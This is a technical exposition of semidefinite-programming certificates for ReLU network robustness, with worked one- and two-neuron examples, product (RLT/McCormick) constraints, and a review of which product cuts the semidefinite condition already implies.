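# Product constraints and cutting planes for tightening semidefinite certificates of ReLU networks

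## How a semidefinite program certifies a ReLU network, and why the certificate can be loose

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, called the pre-activation, using fixed weights. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), z = max(a, 0), which outputs a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The network can change its answer when an input is altered too slightly for a person to notice, and an input altered this way is called an adversarial example. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated region around an input, which a search that finds none does not provide.

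Semidefinite programming is one way to produce certificates. It is a form of convex optimisation that solves for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues (a positive semidefinite matrix), where the objective and all other constraints are linear in the matrix's entries. Most later work extends the program from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). The program's certificates are sound, but it often fails to certify networks that are safe. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding products of known bounds, linear cuts, nonnegativity constraints on all pairwise products, and nonconvex cuts.

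### The verification problem

Take a small network with two hidden layers:

x₁ = max(W₀x₀ + b₀, 0),  x₂ = max(W₁x₁ + b₁, 0),  y = W₂x₂ + b₂.

x₀ is the input, the matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold constant offsets, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output y holds one score per class, and the network assigns the class with the highest score. The allowed inputs are all x₀ that differ from a fixed input x̄, such as an image of a handwritten digit, by at most a radius ε in each coordinate. The score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class is a linear function of y. For each rival, the verification problem is to find the smallest value t of this difference over all allowed inputs. If t is positive for every rival, the label cannot change.

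Finding t exactly is NP-hard. A relaxation enlarges the set of allowed neuron values to a convex set, which makes the minimum easy to compute but possibly too low. The relaxed minimum r therefore satisfies r ≤ t. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* that r > 0 certifies the network, while r ≤ 0 < t leaves the result undecided. The difference t − r is the relaxation gap.

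### From ReLU to a matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that three conditions together pin down the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z(z − a) = 0.

The equation forces z to equal 0 or a, and the inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. A bound l ≤ x ≤ u on a neuron or an input also has a quadratic form, because x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0:

x² − (l + u)x + lu ≤ 0.

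For the inputs, l and u are x̄ − ε and x̄ + ε. For hidden neurons, they come from a quick calculation. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes the smallest and largest sum each neuron could receive given the bounds on the previous layer.

The verification problem now has only linear and quadratic constraints. To make the quadratic ones linear, stack a 1 and all the neuron values into one vector v = (1, x₀, x₁, x₂) and form the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ. Every entry of P is a product of two neuron values, and the leading 1 means that the first row holds the values themselves. Write P[x] for the entry that stands for x and P[xz] for the entry that stands for the product xz. The constraints become

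P[z] ≥ 0,  P[z] ≥ P[a],  P[z²] = P[za],  P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu.

Since a is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer plus a constant, P[a] and P[za] are weighted sums of entries of P, and all four conditions are linear.

A matrix with a 1 in its top left corner has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The remaining difficulty is all in the rank condition, so the basic semidefinite relaxation drops it and keeps the semidefinite condition. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, attribute the relaxation's looseness to this step. If x is the column of neuron values and X is the block of their products, a true run of the network has X = xxᵀ. The relaxation requires only that X − xxᵀ be positive semidefinite, whereas equality also requires it to be negative semidefinite.

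For any random vector (1, x, z), the averages of the products of pairs of entries form a positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the corner, and every such matrix arises in this way. So the relaxed program searches over probability distributions of neuron values, and each constraint has to hold only on average. The matrix has rank one if the distribution puts all its probability on a single run of the network, and higher rank otherwise.

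### One neuron by hand

The looseness is already visible with a single neuron z = max(x, 0) and a single input with l ≤ x ≤ u. The standard of comparison is the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex region around one ReLU. It consists of z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and, when l is negative and u positive, the upper line

z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −4 and u = 1 the line is z ≤ (x + 4)/5, so at x = 0 the triangle allows z up to 0.8. The true value there is 0.

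To find what the basic semidefinite relaxation allows, notice that 2z − x = |x| for a true ReLU, so that (2z − x)² = x². This relation survives in the relaxed program: expand the square, use P[z²] = P[xz], and what remains is P[(2z − x)²] = P[x²]. The semidefinite condition then contributes the rule that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the square, so (2P[z] − P[x])² ≤ P[x²]. The input bound caps P[x²] at (l + u)P[x] − lu. Write x and z for P[x] and P[z], take the root, and the result is

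z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu)) / 2.

For l = −4 and u = 1 at x = 0, this gives z ≤ √4/2 = 1, which is looser than the triangle's bound of 0.8. The relaxation reaches 1 when x is 2 or −2 with equal probability and z is the true ReLU output, 2 or 0, so that x averages 0 and z averages 1. The input x = 2 lies outside the interval, but the squared bound does not exclude it because it only requires the average of (x + 4)(1 − x) to be nonnegative. This product is −6 at x = 2 and +6 at x = −2, so its average is 0.

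The semidefinite bound equals the ReLU at x = l and x = u. Between them it is a concave curve, so it never falls below the triangle's straight line. Often the excess in the middle does not affect the final answer. If the question is only how large z can get, the relaxed maximum is at x = u and is exact for every positive u unless l < −3u. On the interval from −4 to 1, l is less than −3u, and the curve peaks at x = 7/12, where z = 25/24. This exceeds the true maximum of 1 by 1/24. Batten and colleagues, who plot the two regions for this interval, point out that the semidefinite region is inexact even for neurons that never switch. With l = −4 and u = 0, the true output is always zero, but the formula allows z = 0.5 at x = −1. The triangle relaxation is exact in that case.

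### Several neurons at once

Given this result, the reason to use the semidefinite program at all is that it treats neurons jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and two neurons, z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The task is to bound z₁ + z₂, whose true maximum is 2ε.

Each pre-activation ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the triangle relaxation gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. The sum is at most x₁ + 2ε, which reaches 3ε. In the semidefinite relaxation, the one-neuron argument bounds each z by half of its pre-activation plus half the square root of the matrix entry for the pre-activation's square. Since (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², the entries for the two squares sum to at most 4ε². The two roots therefore add up to at most 2√2 ε, and the bound on z₁ + z₂ is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The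 relaxation gap shrinks from ε to 0.41ε because a larger entry for (x₁ + x₂)² leaves less room for the entry for (x₁ − x₂)², a trade-off that constraints on one neuron at a time cannot express.

The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear bound grows with network size. For m hidden neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of ±1, the same authors prove that the linear bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

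Their experiments used three networks that classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 test images. The most informative network has layers of 200, 100 and 50 hidden neurons and was trained to resist attacks, without regard to any certificate. The linear relaxation certified none of its test images, while the semidefinite one left 18% uncertified. An attack succeeded on 9%, so the network's true error lies between 9% and 18%, and the relaxation gap accounts for at most half of the uncertified images. A stronger attack might succeed on some of the remaining images, since the uncertified images came much closer to misclassification under attack (an average margin of 1.2, against 4.5 for certified ones).

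According to *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025), semidefinite relaxations are still among the tightest available. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) also reports that they are typically tighter than most other convex methods, but that their roughly cubic solving time makes them impractical for medium-sized networks.

### Why a redundant constraint can help

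Every true run of the network already satisfies the constraints that researchers add to this program, so adding them doesn't change the exact problem. They can still matter in the relaxed problem, because the relaxed set also contains higher-rank matrices that correspond to no run. A constraint that removes no rank-one matrix may remove some of these. For example, the triangle's upper line, which every real input to the neuron satisfies, limits z to at most 0.8 at x = 0, so it excludes the matrix behind z = 1 at that point.

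The form of the input bound matters. If the program contained only the linear version, l ≤ P[x] ≤ u, nothing would limit P[x²]. Since z can be as large as (P[x] + √P[x²])/2, the program would then return no finite bound. The squared version, P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu, does limit P[x²]. Combined with P[x]² ≤ P[x²], it also forces P[x] to lie between l and u, so it implies the linear version in both the exact and relaxed problems. The squared version adds nothing to the linear one in the exact problem, but the relaxed problem needs it. It is the simplest case of multiplying two known bounds together, a technique that extends to pairs of different neurons.

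Bounds on hidden neurons also add no information to the exact problem, because they follow from the input bounds and the weights. But the relaxation can be much looser without them. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the squared bounds at the intermediate layers, more than 90% of the images went uncertified.

### Constraints as multipliers in a proof

The same program has a second form, the dual, in which the solver looks for a proof directly. Return to the neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 and consider the identity

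25/24 − z = (1/6)(x + 4)(1 − x) + (2/3) z(x − z) + (1/6)(x − 2z + 3/2)².

Multiplying out shows that the identity holds for all numbers x and z. On a true run of the network, (x + 4)(1 − x) is nonnegative, z(x − z) is zero, and a square is never negative, so the identity certifies that z ≤ 25/24. The weights 1/6 and 2/3 are the multipliers of the squared bound and the ReLU equation. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x do not appear, so their multipliers are zero and deleting them would not change this bound.

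Now add the triangle's upper line to the list. A better proof becomes available:

1 − z = [(x + 4)/5 − z] + (1/25)(x + 4)(1 − x) + (1/25)(x − 1)².

The new constraint enters with multiplier 1, the ReLU equation drops out, and the bound is exact.

In general, each added constraint gives the proof one more multiplier. The solver can recover the old proof by setting that multiplier to zero, so adding a constraint never worsens the bound. If the multiplier is zero in the best proof, the constraint did not help. A certificate does not need the best multipliers, since any set that makes the leftover quadratic nonnegative everywhere proves some bound.

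Control theorists call this device the S-procedure. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used it in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* to build a verification method later called DeepSDP. They describe the input region and the activation functions by quadratic constraints, attach a multiplier to each, and add the weighted constraint matrices to a matrix that encodes the safety claim. If some choice of multipliers makes the sum negative semidefinite, the claim holds for every input in the region. Besides the 2018 ReLU conditions, they include an inequality for every pair of neurons, based on the fact that the ReLU's slope between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1.

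If interval bounds show that a neuron is always active, the constraint z ≥ a becomes the equation z = a, and its multiplier may take either sign. Fazlyab and colleagues note that this extra freedom can tighten the result.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) shows that DeepSDP is the dual of a relaxation over a lifted matrix. For one neuron, the dual has four multipliers, one each for the input interval, the ReLU equation, z ≥ a and z ≥ 0. The relaxation and its dual may have different optimal values, but the values are equal when both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

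### When the relaxation is exact

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied when the relaxation stays exact without the rank condition. The paper considers a modified attack problem, which is to find the nearest x to a given input x̂ whose output lies within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. For a single neuron, the relaxation is exact if and only if ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}). For example, with ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −1, it is loose precisely when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1.

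For one hidden layer with weights W, Zhang gives sufficient conditions for the relaxation to be exact. It is trivially exact if the output at x̂ already lies within ρ of the target, because the distance is then zero. Otherwise, let q be the smallest entry of ẑ and let κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, which measures how badly conditioned the weights are. The relaxation is exact if ρ < q/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller than q²/(2ρκ) in absolute value. Roughly, these two conditions require a target the layer can produce, a small radius, and a starting point that is not too far off.

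Vectors make it easiest to see why depth spoils this. Any positive semidefinite P is a matrix of dot products between vectors, one for each neuron and a unit vector e for the leading 1. A neuron's value is the component of its vector along e, and P has rank one exactly when all the vectors lie on the line through e. Suppose x̂ is negative and ẑ > ρ > 0. If the neuron's output vector z is fixed, the nearest allowed input vector is at distance ‖z‖ + |x̂| cos θ from x̂e, where θ is the angle between z and e. Turning z away from e shrinks the second term, so the solution stays on the line only if turning also lengthens z enough to offset this reduction.

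With one layer, z must lie in a ball of radius ρ around ẑe. The point of the ball nearest the origin is on the line, and moving z away from that point along the surface quickly lengthens it. Zhang then applies the ReLU twice, which computes the same function because max(max(x, 0), 0) = max(x, 0). The ball now constrains only the outer ReLU's vector, while the inner ReLU's vector must lie within a hyperboloid. Points on the side of a hyperboloid can be almost as close to the origin as its tip, so turning z away from the line improves the objective, and the optimal matrix has a rank above one.

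Zhang's experiments closely match the theory. On a convolutional MNIST network, with 1,000 instances for each depth and radius, the solution had rank one in every case for a single layer and in no case for two or more layers. The algorithm uses local search and could in principle miss an exact solution, but Zhang reports that it consistently found one whenever the relaxation was tight.

The usual attack problem, which requires only that a rival class win, is the limit of Zhang's problem as ρ goes to infinity, and the relaxation is generally loose in that limit. The newer exactness results of Azuma and colleagues are also limited to one layer. They cover a single neuron, a layer with an ellipsoidal input region, and a layer with a box-shaped input region if the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each neuron has a single input.

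## Multiplying bounds in pairs: the reformulation-linearization technique

The squared bound comes from multiplying x − l by u − x. The same step works for any two linear inequalities that hold on every run of the network. If we write each one as a quantity that is at least zero, multiply the two quantities, and replace every product of variables with its entry of P, we get a linear constraint on P that every run satisfies.

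*Reformulation-Linearization Methods for Global Optimization* (Sherali and Liberti, 2007) describes the two steps that give the technique (RLT) its name. The reformulation step adds the products as extra nonlinear constraints, and the linearization step replaces each product of variables with a single new variable. Sherali and Liberti call x − l and u − x bound-factors, and αx − β from any other inequality αx ≥ β a constraint-factor.

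Adams and Sherali began this work in 1986 with problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, so that x² = x. Suppose such a variable must also satisfy x ≤ 1/2. A linear program that ignores the 0–1 requirement allows every x from 0 to 1/2. Multiplying 1/2 − x ≥ 0 by x ≥ 0 gives x/2 − x² ≥ 0. Replacing x² with x leaves −x/2 ≥ 0, so x = 0, the only 0–1 value that satisfies x ≤ 1/2. The product helps because x² = x makes the quadratic inequality linear. In a ReLU network, z² = za plays a similar role.

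Multiplying more factors at a time gives tighter programs, and with n binary variables, products of n factors recover the exact convex hull. Sherali and Adams later covered both discrete and continuous problems in a book. The lifted matrix P has entries only for products of two neuron values, so its cuts come from multiplying two inequalities at a time.

### Four inequalities for one product

Let x lie between l and u, and let y lie between l′ and u′. Expanding (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 gives xy − l′x − ly + ll′ ≥ 0, which is a lower limit on P[xy]. The other three products of a bound on x with a bound on y work the same way:

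- (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≥ l′P[x] + lP[y] − ll′
- (u − x)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≥ u′P[x] + uP[y] − uu′
- (u − x)(y − l′) ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≤ l′P[x] + uP[y] − ul′
- (x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0 gives P[xy] ≤ u′P[x] + lP[y] − lu′

These are the McCormick inequalities, from McCormick's *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (1976). Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth credit Al-Khayyal and Falk with showing that the four inequalities describe the convex hull of all triples (x, y, xy), so no convex constraint on those three quantities alone can improve on them. The inequalities are exact at the ends of the intervals. For instance, if x = l, the first and fourth together force P[xy] = lP[y].

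Setting y = x turns the third and fourth inequalities into P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu, which is the squared bound. The first two become P[(x − l)²] ≥ 0 and P[(u − x)²] ≥ 0, which hold for every positive semidefinite P. So the basic relaxation already contains one useful product for each neuron it bounds, and Batten and colleagues point out that the squared bound comes from this technique. For a hidden neuron whose output z lies between 0 and u, the squared bound is P[z²] ≤ uP[z], the linearised form of z(u − z) ≥ 0.

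### What the products and the semidefinite condition do together

The McCormick inequalities limit P[xy] using only the averages of x and y. The semidefinite condition also uses their variances, P[x²] − P[x]² and P[y²] − P[y]². It requires P[xy] to differ from P[x]P[y] by at most the square root of the product of these variances.

Which limit is tighter depends on the point. Let x and y both lie between 0 and 1. If P[x] = P[y] = 0.5 and P[x²] = P[y²] = 0.3, each variance is 0.05, and the semidefinite condition keeps P[xy] between 0.2 and 0.3, while the McCormick inequalities allow 0 to 0.5. If instead P[x] = P[x²] = 0.1 and P[y] = P[y²] = 0.5, the semidefinite condition allows −0.1 to 0.2, while the McCormick inequalities allow 0 to 0.1.

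Anstreicher (2007), in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, measured how much the semidefinite condition and the product constraints add to each other in general quadratic problems. Work on neural networks usually cites the 2009 journal version. For two variables between 0 and 1, the set of values (P[x], P[y], P[x²], P[xy], P[y²]) that satisfy all the product constraints has volume 1/60. Adding the semidefinite condition reduces the volume to 1/240, which removes 75% of the set. The share that remains depends on the averages. It is one ninth at P[x] = P[y] = 0.5, but about 79% at P[x] = 0.01 and P[y] = 0.1.

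Anstreicher and Burer proved that for two variables, the products and the semidefinite condition together give the convex hull of the true values, so the relaxation cannot be tightened further. With three variables, these constraints no longer suffice.

The same paper reports bounds for 15 problems, each of which maximises a nonconvex quadratic function of 30 variables between 0 and 1. The average gap to the true optimum was 76.94% with the products but not the semidefinite condition, 5.58% with the semidefinite condition and only the squared bounds, and 0.41% with the two sets of constraints together. The first two relaxations each took about one second per problem, while the combined one took more than 200 seconds on the same 2.8 GHz desktop computer.

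Anstreicher's *On Convex Relaxations for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2010) reports a similar result from a larger test of 54 problems with 20 to 60 variables. Adding the products of bounds lowered the semidefinite program's average gap from 5.969% to 0.499%. In 29 problems, the bound was exact to numerical precision and the solution matrix had rank one. Adding inequalities on triples of variables then closed the gap in 24 of the other 25.

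Products do not always help, however. The 2007 paper also considers how far apart n points in a unit square can be, for n up to 50. The products alone bounded the smallest squared distance by 2, the squared diagonal of the square, which is the worst possible bound. The semidefinite condition with squared bounds gave 1 + 1/(n − 1), and adding the remaining products did not change it. Narrower bounds on the variables did help. By symmetry, half of the points can be assigned to the right half of the square, and half of those to its upper half. This cut both relaxations' bounds by a factor of about four.

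Neither family of problems closely resembles a ReLU network. A network's quadratic constraints are mostly ReLU equations, which already link many entries of P, so the twelvefold reduction in gap on the box-constrained problems does not indicate how much the gap would shrink in verification.

### The products available in one ReLU layer

Consider a layer with inputs xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, and neurons with pre-activations aⱼ between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, where Lⱼ is negative and Uⱼ positive. The output zⱼ then lies between 0 and Uⱼ. Six kinds of linear quantity are nonnegative on every true run:

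- xᵢ − lᵢ and uᵢ − xᵢ, from the bounds on an input;
- zⱼ and Uⱼ − zⱼ, from the bounds on an output;
- mⱼ = zⱼ − aⱼ, the negative part, from z ≥ a;
- Tⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ − Lⱼ) − (Uⱼ − Lⱼ)zⱼ, the room left under the triangle's upper line.

Any two of these give a product constraint. The table has one example for each kind of pair.

| Pair | Product | Constraint on P |
|---|---|---|
| Input and input | (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uₖ − xₖ) ≥ 0 | P[xᵢxₖ] ≤ uₖP[xᵢ] + lᵢP[xₖ] − lᵢuₖ |
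| Input and output | (xᵢ − lᵢ)zⱼ ≥ 0 | P[xᵢzⱼ] ≥ lᵢP[zⱼ] |
| Output and output | zⱼ(Uₖ − zₖ) ≥ 0 | P[zⱼzₖ] ≤ UₖP[zⱼ] |
| Input and z ≥ a | (uᵢ − xᵢ)mⱼ ≥ 0 | P[xᵢzⱼ] − P[xᵢaⱼ] ≤ uᵢ(P[zⱼ] − P[aⱼ]) |
| Output and z ≥ a | zⱼmₖ ≥ 0 | P[zⱼzₖ] ≥ P[zⱼaₖ] |
| z ≥ a and z ≥ a | mⱼmₖ ≥ 0 | P[zⱼzₖ] + P[aⱼaₖ] ≥ P[zⱼaₖ] + P[aⱼzₖ] |
| Input and triangle line | (xᵢ − lᵢ)Tⱼ ≥ 0 | P[xᵢTⱼ] ≥ lᵢP[Tⱼ] |
| Output and triangle line | zⱼTₖ ≥ 0 | (Uₖ − Lₖ)P[zⱼzₖ] ≤ UₖP[zⱼaₖ] − UₖLₖP[zⱼ] |
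| z ≥ a and triangle line | mⱼTₖ ≥ 0 | P[zⱼTₖ] ≥ P[aⱼTₖ] |
| Triangle line and triangle line | TⱼTₖ ≥ 0 | P[TⱼTₖ] ≥ 0 |

Expanding P[zⱼaₖ] in entries of P gives one term for each input of neuron k, and expanding P[aⱼaₖ] gives one for every pair of inputs. A McCormick inequality involves only one product entry and two averages, regardless of the layer's width.

Some of the products are redundant because the semidefinite condition or the ReLU equations already imply them. One is mⱼ² ≥ 0, the only product that Ma and Sojoudi found missing from the basic relaxation.

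In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio use part of this list. They keep three of the four McCormick inequalities for the product of an input and an output, leaving out (uᵢ − xᵢ)(Uⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0. They also multiply outputs by the triangle line. They consider mⱼmₖ and TⱼTₖ but reject both as too weak to help. They do not consider the products of z ≥ a with an input bound or with the triangle line.

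### One neuron with products added

For a single neuron z = max(x, 0), the input x is also the pre-activation, so l and u bound both. The program in the earlier example limited x but not z. For l = −4 and u = 1, it allowed z = 1 at x = 0, where the triangle allows at most 0.8. The formula depends only on l + u and lu, and at x = 0 only on lu, so it also gives 1 for l = −1 and u = 4, where the triangle again gives 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

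The calculation is easiest with z and m = z − x. Write Z for P[z²] and M for P[m²]. The ReLU equation makes P[zm] zero. Since x = z − m, it follows that P[x²] = Z + M, and at x = 0 the squared input bound becomes Z + M ≤ −lu = 4 in both cases. An average of zero for x also means that z and m have the same average, t. The matrix for (1, z, m) is then

(1, t, t)
(t, Z, 0)
(t, 0, M)

and for positive Z and M it is positive semidefinite exactly when t²/Z + t²/M ≤ 1. The largest t comes from Z = M = 2, which gives t = 1.

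Take l = −4 and u = 1, and add the product z(1 − z) ≥ 0, which is Z ≤ t. Since t is at most 1, Z must now stay below 2. In that range a larger Z always leaves more room for t, so the best choice is Z = t and M = 4 − t. The condition becomes

t + t²/(4 − t) ≤ 1, or 4t ≤ 4 − t,

and t is at most 0.8, the triangle's value.

For l = −1 and u = 4, the corresponding product constraint is z(4 − z) ≥ 0, which gives Z ≤ 4t. The old solution, with Z = 2 and t = 1, satisfies it, so the bound stays at 1. But the negative part m lies between 0 and −l = 1, so m(−l − m) ≥ 0, which gives M ≤ t. The algebra is then the same with Z and M exchanged, and the bound falls to 0.8.

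The old solution shows why the two cases need different products. In both, the input is 2 or −2 with equal probability. When u = 1, the output z = 2 exceeds its bound of 1, and z(1 − z) averages −1. When l = −1, the negative part m = 2 exceeds its bound of 1, and m(1 − m) averages −1. At other values of x, the worst-case input is plus or minus √((l + u)x − lu). Its magnitude always lies between −l and u, so it goes past whichever end of the interval is nearer to zero. The product for that end, together with the squared input bound, brings the relaxation down to the triangle's line along the whole interval.

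With both products present, the squared input bound is not even needed. Let p = z/u and q = m/(−l). Then

1 − p − q = (1 − p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2pq

for all numbers p and q. On average the square is nonnegative, the two products make the next two terms nonnegative, and the ReLU equation makes the last one zero. So p + q ≤ 1, which rearranges to z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). The converse step is also short. Multiplying the triangle's room T by z and using zm = 0 gives −l times z(u − z), and multiplying T by m gives u times m(−l − m). In the table above, these are the diagonal cases of zⱼTₖ and mⱼTₖ.

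The basic relaxation already includes z(u − z) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron with a squared bound, so the improvement from 1 to 0.8 in the first case is new only where the program leaves the output unbounded. The basic relaxation does not include m(−l − m) ≥ 0, which matters for neurons whose interval extends further above zero than below it. At l = 0 this product forces m = 0, which makes the relaxation exact for an always-active neuron. At u = 0 the product z(u − z) ≥ 0 makes it exact for an inactive neuron by forcing P[z²] = 0, which removes the false value z = 0.5 found earlier for l = −4.

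A single neuron has no off-diagonal products, so we return to the example with two neurons, z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with inputs between −ε and ε. The basic relaxation bounds z₁ + z₂ by about 2.41ε, while the true maximum is 2ε. The solution that attains this bound has P[m₁m₂] of about −0.21ε², so the constraint m₁m₂ ≥ 0 excludes it.

To find the new bound, take ε = 1 and write s = m₁ + m₂, d = m₁ − m₂, S = P[s²] and D = P[d²]. The product m₁m₂ ≥ 0 now reads D ≤ S. The two ReLU equations add up to P[x₁s] + P[x₂d] + (S + D)/2 = 0. Since P[x₂²] ≤ 1, the entry P[x₂d] is at least −√D, and therefore P[x₁s] ≤ √D − (S + D)/2. For S up to 1 the right side is largest at D = S, where it equals √S − S. Because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + s,

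P[(z₁ + z₂)²] = 4P[x₁²] + 4P[x₁s] + S ≤ 4 + 4√S − 3S ≤ 16/3,

and values of S above 1 give less than 5. The bound on z₁ + z₂ is the square root of 16/3, about 2.31, and the relaxation attains it. One off-diagonal product has closed a quarter of the gap.

### How many products there are

A layer with n inputs and n neurons has 2n nonnegative quantities from its inputs and 4n from its outputs. Multiplying each of these 6n quantities by itself and by every other gives 6n(6n + 1)/2 = 18n² + 3n products, or 180,300 for n = 100. The basic relaxation has three ReLU conditions for each neuron and one squared bound for each input, for a total of 400 constraints at n = 100. The 201 × 201 matrix for this layer has 20,301 distinct entries, so there are almost nine products for each entry they constrain.

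The smaller selection of Lan and colleagues also grows as n². They count 2nᵢ₊₁² + 3nᵢnᵢ₊₁ − 2nᵢ₊₁ inequalities between a layer of nᵢ neurons and one of nᵢ₊₁, and the network's first layer needs n₀² − n₀ more for pairs of inputs. When both layers have n neurons, the formula gives 5n² − 2n, which is 49,800 for n = 100 and 199,600 for n = 200. The layer relaxation needs these inequalities for each layer, so at a fixed width the total grows in proportion to depth. A single matrix for the whole network also has entries for pairs of neurons in distant layers, so its number of possible products grows as the square of the total number of neurons.

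Except in small networks, the full set of products takes too much memory and solver time, but a program rarely needs all of it. One of Anstreicher's 60-variable problems has 7,080 off-diagonal products, four for each pair of variables, and 1,199 of them were enough to close its gap. For general mixed-integer solvers, Bestuzheva (2022) proposes an algorithm that adds only those products of constraints and bound-factors that the current relaxed solution is likely to violate. Lan and colleagues instead rank the input–output products by the size of the network's weights and add a chosen fraction.

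## Which product constraints the semidefinite condition already implies

Researchers disagree on whether any of these products are worth adding. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the basic relaxation already implies one of them and conclude that product cuts "will only increase computation time without reducing the relaxation gap". Two years later, Lan and colleagues added product cuts to the layer relaxation and reported tighter bounds. They discuss the earlier paper's nonconvex cuts but not its proposition about products.

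The proposition is correct, but it covers only products of constraints on the same neuron. The cuts that Lan and colleagues found useful involve two different neurons, or a neuron and an input.

### A neuron's own products

Ma and Sojoudi multiply only the two lower ReLU inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. With m = z − a, these state that z and m are nonnegative, so a single neuron has three products: z², zm and m². P[z²] is a diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix, so it is never negative, and the relaxation already sets P[zm] to zero. That leaves m² ≥ 0, which becomes

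P[z²] − 2P[za] + P[a²] ≥ 0.

To show that the cut follows from the basic relaxation, Ma and Sojoudi take the block of P that covers two adjacent layers. Let A hold the products within the earlier layer, C the products within the later layer, and B the products between the two. If the block is positive semidefinite, so is its Schur complement A − BC†Bᵀ, where C† is the pseudoinverse of C. Multiplying on the left by the weights W and on the right by Wᵀ shows that the diagonal entries of WAWᵀ − WBC†BᵀWᵀ are nonnegative. Ma and Sojoudi then use the ReLU equation, which makes the diagonals of C and WB equal, to replace the subtracted term with BᵀWᵀ. This gives P[a²] ≥ P[za] for every neuron, and adding P[z²] − P[za] = 0 gives the cut.

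The replacement step needs one more argument, because C and WB agree only on their diagonals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the diagonal entry of WBC†BᵀWᵀ for each neuron is at least P[za]²/P[z²], which equals P[za]. There is also a much shorter proof. Since m is a linear combination of the entries of v, P[m²] equals qᵀPq for some vector q, which is nonnegative when P is positive semidefinite.

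Ma and Sojoudi leave out off-diagonal products such as z₁z₂ because they do not appear in the original quadratic problem. In the relaxation, however, P[z₁z₂] is an entry of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, so restricting it also restricts the other entries. In a layer of n neurons, the two inequalities give 3n diagonal products but 2n(n − 1) off-diagonal ones, or 300 and 19,800 for n = 100.

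The proposition does not cover products with the bounds l and u either, and the semidefinite condition does not imply all of these, even for a single neuron. For example, m(−l − m) ≥ 0 tightened the earlier one-neuron bound. Ma and Sojoudi's experiments compare the basic relaxation with their own algorithm and a penalty method. None of the runs includes product cuts, so only the proof supports their conclusion about those cuts.

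### How to tell whether a product is new

Every product constraint has the form P[q] ≥ 0, where q is a quadratic function of the neuron values. Because P stands for averages over arbitrary real vectors, the semidefinite condition alone implies P[q] ≥ 0 exactly when q is nonnegative for all real inputs. It therefore implies P[m₁²] ≥ 0 but not P[m₁m₂] ≥ 0, since m₁m₂ equals −1 at m₁ = 1 and m₂ = −1. These values violate m₂ ≥ 0, but the relaxation enforces that constraint only on average.

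The semidefinite condition and the program's other constraints can together imply a product constraint. As in the multiplier proofs, adding P[q] ≥ 0 changes nothing if q is a sum of those other constraints, weighted by valid multipliers, plus a quadratic that is nonnegative everywhere.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) characterises the quadratic inequalities that a ReLU layer satisfies. Once the signs of the pre-activations are fixed, their absolute values determine both a and z, so each inequality becomes a quadratic form in nonnegative numbers. The inequality holds for the layer if and only if the matrix of this form is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, meaning that the form is never negative at nonnegative vectors. The product m₁m₂ meets this weaker requirement, so it is valid for the network even though the semidefinite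 condition does not imply it.

### The four observations

Lan and colleagues begin with products of bounds. If every value x is nonnegative and lies between l and u, then for any two values in adjacent layers or in the same layer,

lₖP[xⱼ] ≤ P[xⱼxₖ] ≤ uₖP[xⱼ].

For layers of nᵢ and nᵢ₊₁ neurons, this gives 2(nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁)² inequalities, or 80,000 when both layers have 100 neurons. They then make four observations about which products to add.

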